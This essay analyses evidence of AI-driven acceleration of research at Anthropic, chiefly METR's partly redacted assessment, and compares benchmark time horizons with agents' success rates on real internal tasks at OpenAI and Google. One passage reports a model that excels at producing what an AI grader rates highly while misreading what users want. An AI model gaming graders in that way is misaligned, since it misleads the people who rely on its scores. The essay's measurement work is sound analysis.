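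The fourfold figure is doubtful too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, it would mean AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included, which Redwood thinks very unlikely. Measures based on output also have problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day by mid-2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

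### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's position shifted over the summer. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

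The material METR received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews, according to METR's list, which the newsletter thezvi reprints. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. It also had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

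The main published result is METR's estimate that the AECI of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had previously reported 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. They are at the far end of the later line, where each point affects the slope most. They also make the estimate less dependent on Mythos Preview than the April ratios were.

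METR is less certain than its regression's interval implies. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed among themselves. The interval covers uncertainty in the fitted slopes, but not uncertainty about whether rising scores on these benchmarks mean faster progress in general.

### A jump or a steeper line

METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out some of the models, and nearly every version gave a ratio of about two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). So it is unlikely that a few odd scores produced the result, but a bend may still be the wrong shape to fit.

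The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that part of the recent gain was a one-off jump. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring such a jump in ability. After allowing for it, Ord finds that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. The size of this correction is plausible. If the old rate was 13.6 points a year, 1.9 times that rate adds 25.8 points in a year and 1.4 times adds 19.0. The difference of 6.8 points is not much more than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend line.

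Later models can help to distinguish a jump from a bend. If there had only been a jump, scores would have kept rising at the old rate afterwards, and the estimated ratio would have drifted back towards 1 as more models came out. Instead, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the unreleased models. This is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, as in Ord's figure of 1.4. Another large training run among the new models could also have raised the ratio.

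Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores were just the part left unredacted. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers who accept this reply are trusting METR's judgement instead of the regression.

METR also gives reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The slope ratio is the new rate divided by the old one, so if the old rate was 20% below normal, the ratio should be 1.5 instead of 1.9. Anthropic's acceleration does look smaller when METR compares its models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic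 may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data on this point, expecting to undermine METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. Some growth rates seemed to be rising further towards the end of METR's investigation, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical impact. Scores on mathematics benchmarks, for example, have hardly risen any faster, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

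### From the acceleration to its cause

The regression would give the same 1.9 whether the cause was AI assistance, a better research team, new training data or a larger budget. METR used other evidence to narrow down the causes.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It bases this on Anthropic's internal figures, which are much better evidence than outside estimates of compute. METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of its reasoning, any of these could have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted.

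METR roughly estimates that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, and the published part consists largely of what staff said. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had made similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them.

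In the interviews, researchers described giving Claude many ideas at once and keeping those that worked. They said AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and that there are only early signs of it making important contributions without people. By Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year.

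80,000 Hours adds that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. This timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration than it seems, because METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. That growth also reconciles METR's conclusion with Anthropic's in April, since people could have made most of the advances behind Mythos Preview and AI could still account for most of the extra speed six months later.

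The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38% of current progress. Without AI assistance the rate would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The formula behind Anthropic's April estimate, with an exponent e of 0.19, also gives 1.6 for a twelvefold rise in productivity. This agreement is weak evidence because it depends on the Slack polls and on an exponent inferred from one rounded number.

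### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR on the day of publication, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

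Anthropic then went further in a filing for its stock market listing, 80,000 Hours reports. It said it had crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. In August it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's decision had to rest partly on judgement. The filing makes it harder to dismiss METR's finding as an outsider's misreading, but it is not independent evidence, because Anthropic and METR used much the same data.

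### How compute can matter most without causing the acceleration

METR's conclusion about compute is compatible with that of Mertens and colleagues, who attribute most of the rise in frontier scores to compute. Their claim is about how much compute has added to capability, while METR's is about whether it began to add more each year.

In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, capability is k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b stands for data and methods. The yearly gain is therefore

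k × (yearly growth in ln F) + (yearly growth in b).

If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, ln F rises by the same amount every year, and the first term stays constant. Steady exponential growth in compute can therefore raise capability a great deal without making it rise any faster. An invented split of the AECI's yearly gains shows how this could work:

| Source of gain | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year since | Change |
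|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Data and methods | 3.6 | 15.8 | +12.2 |
| Total | 13.6 | 25.8 | +12.2 |

The index rises by 53 points over two years at the old rate and one year at the new rate. Compute accounts for 30 of those points, or 57%, but for none of the acceleration. A regression on models from the whole period could therefore correctly show that compute was the largest source of progress, while a forecast based only on compute would miss the doubling in the rate of progress.

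This separation is valid only if k stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements in methods help more at larger scale. If Anthropic's recent improvements are of this kind, each tenfold increase in compute now adds more than it used to, and part of the acceleration results from the combination of compute and methods.

METR's finding also covers only the growth of training compute, but AI assistants and the experiments they help researchers carry out need chips too. A company with the same assistants but far fewer chips might not get the same acceleration.

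## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured Anthropic's acceleration with scores on well-specified tests. Most benchmarks consist of such tests because a program has to be able to mark the answers. If the tests leave out what makes ordinary work hard, a fit can predict scores accurately and still mislead people about what models can do at work.

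METR designed the time horizon partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear" (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). But Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues also listed differences between their tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes. For example, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few require the model to economise on a limited resource or penalise its mistakes. Lee adds that goals at work can change during a task, and that colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well.

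For a long time, nobody outside the AI companies could tell how much these differences matter. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published success rates for tasks their staff had given to AI agents.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compared these results with time horizons predicted from benchmarks. Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes long inside Google with an 80% success rate. The benchmark predictions are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also estimates that the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

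The predictions of 9 and 6 hours come from a rule of thumb that links the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to METR's horizons. Among the models in METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. If a model with index E₀ has a measured horizon h₀, a model with index E should have a horizon of

h = h₀ · 2^((E − E₀)/5).

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points. That is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

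The rule extrapolates beyond most of the tasks it is based on. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. But this extrapolation explains little of the gap. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours, which is already 15 times OpenAI's internal figure and 27 times Google's.

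### How OpenAI measured success

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the series. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours.

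OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's in almost every respect that affects a horizon:

| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Tasks chosen for testing | Researchers' requests during their work |
| Human time | Measured where possible, otherwise estimated | Estimated |
| Judge of success | A program | An AI classifier |
| Human help | None | At least one intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks (September data) |

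The September success rates therefore included tasks in which a researcher had stepped in. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November figures as counting tasks completed without human intervention, so combining the two series would be risky.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but Naam notes that it covers only one period. The chart is evidence about the size of the gap, but not about whether the gap is growing.

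### Why the levels differ

Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working speed was used to measure task length. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI and Google had such experts in mind when they estimated task lengths, a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

Some requests at work also fail for reasons that have little to do with their length. The researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or one of the agent's tools may break. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed at 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the rest.

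The effect on the horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If OpenAI's two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), a logistic curve through the October figures falls by 0.46 log-odds each time task length doubles. That curve is so flat that tasks with 94% success are only an eighth as long as tasks with 80% success. If the same 15% of requests were bound to fail, the 50% horizon would shrink by only about 40%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such failures, and found that uncertainty about the correction does not change the conclusions much.

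The ratio also exaggerates the difference in ability. Both internal horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks stays roughly flat as the tasks get longer. If tasks inside the companies follow the same pattern, a small improvement could raise both horizons to 30 minutes, which would make the gaps about 18-fold for OpenAI and 12-fold for Google.

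Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. The difference is 2.4 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 39-fold difference in task length on the October curve. Part of the difference in success may be because monitoring tasks are shorter. Still, the choice of tasks alone could produce a gap as large as the one between benchmarks and real work.

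OpenAI's method may also make the agents look better than they are, since tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier than those without one. The gap is very likely real, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. But the ratio of 33 does not measure how far benchmarks overstate ability in general.

Agents with a horizon of 16 minutes can still be useful on longer tasks. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can do some tasks of that length even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. Suppose that a task takes 180 minutes by hand, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first takes an average of 20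 + 0.54 × 180, or 117 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 187 minutes, so starting by hand is faster.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep the company's AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came from people.

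### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included AI research tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

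The models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the absence of useful designs if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. A forecaster who recorded only whether each design was useful would have seen no progress, as can happen with exact-match scores.

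Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI scaling myths*, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify.

Benchmark scores may rise faster than ability at real work because developers train models most effectively on the kinds of task that benchmarks can score. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. It has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where attempts can often be checked, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take a long time to confirm.

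GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of a model whose high benchmark scores did not carry over to real work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. User feedback was mostly negative, despite scores close to the best. These are impressions collected by one writer, so they are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

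### Whether the gap is constant

Benchmark trends can carry over even if benchmark horizons are far too long for real work. If they are always too long by the same factor, both horizons double at the same rate, and the horizon on real work lags by a fixed time. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the predicted horizon doubles every 3.7 months, so a constant 33-fold gap would put real work about a year and a half behind benchmarks.

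ErnestScribbler supports part of this reply by showing that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans change the models' time horizons much more than they change the doubling time of those horizons. But that check used METR's own tasks, so it does not show whether time horizons on real work grow as fast.

Naam argues that benchmark trends do not carry over to real work. He accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap, but OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.7 months and the horizon at work doubles every seven months, a 33-fold gap between them grows to almost 100-fold within a year.

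How much slower the growth is depends on the threshold. The table gives the results of applying the same two-point logistic curve to OpenAI's figures for March and October, and then changing one assumption at a time.

| Horizon at work | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% success, if the October rate for 4–8 hour tasks were 33% instead of 35% | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 months |
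| 80% success on feasible requests, if 15% of all requests were bound to fail | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

In every row, the horizon takes longer to double than the 3.7 months predicted from OpenAI's index, which supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening. But the estimated doubling time ranges from 5 to 19 months, and changing one success rate by two percentage points lowers it from 19 to 8. The estimates in the 80% rows are especially rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour minimum in the data, so results for short tasks would give better estimates.

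The tasks may also have changed. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI warns that employees could have delegated different work as the models improved. If researchers began to delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate the models' progress. The rates could also overstate it, because technical help and monitoring runs, which agents do well, were among the uses that had grown notably since January in OpenAI's September data. If monitoring tasks with a 79% success rate replaced a fifth of all tasks, and the tasks they replaced had succeeded 25% of the time, the overall rate would rise by 11 percentage points without any improvement in the models.

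A fixed set of real requests would remove this problem. A company could save a random sample of them, together with the code and data each one needs, and give the same sample to every new model. People who do not know which model did the work could judge the results, and employees who know the project could do some of the tasks to provide human times. METR could test the same models on its own tasks. The gap is constant if

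log₂(benchmark horizon) − log₂(work horizon)

stays level from one model to the next, at both 50% and 80% success and for each main kind of work.

The company would have to keep the saved requests and their solutions out of its training data. The sample should also include tasks that people did themselves, because delegated tasks alone would provide little evidence of how well the models could do the work people keep for themselves. High-level planning, for example, makes up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's researchers give to agents.
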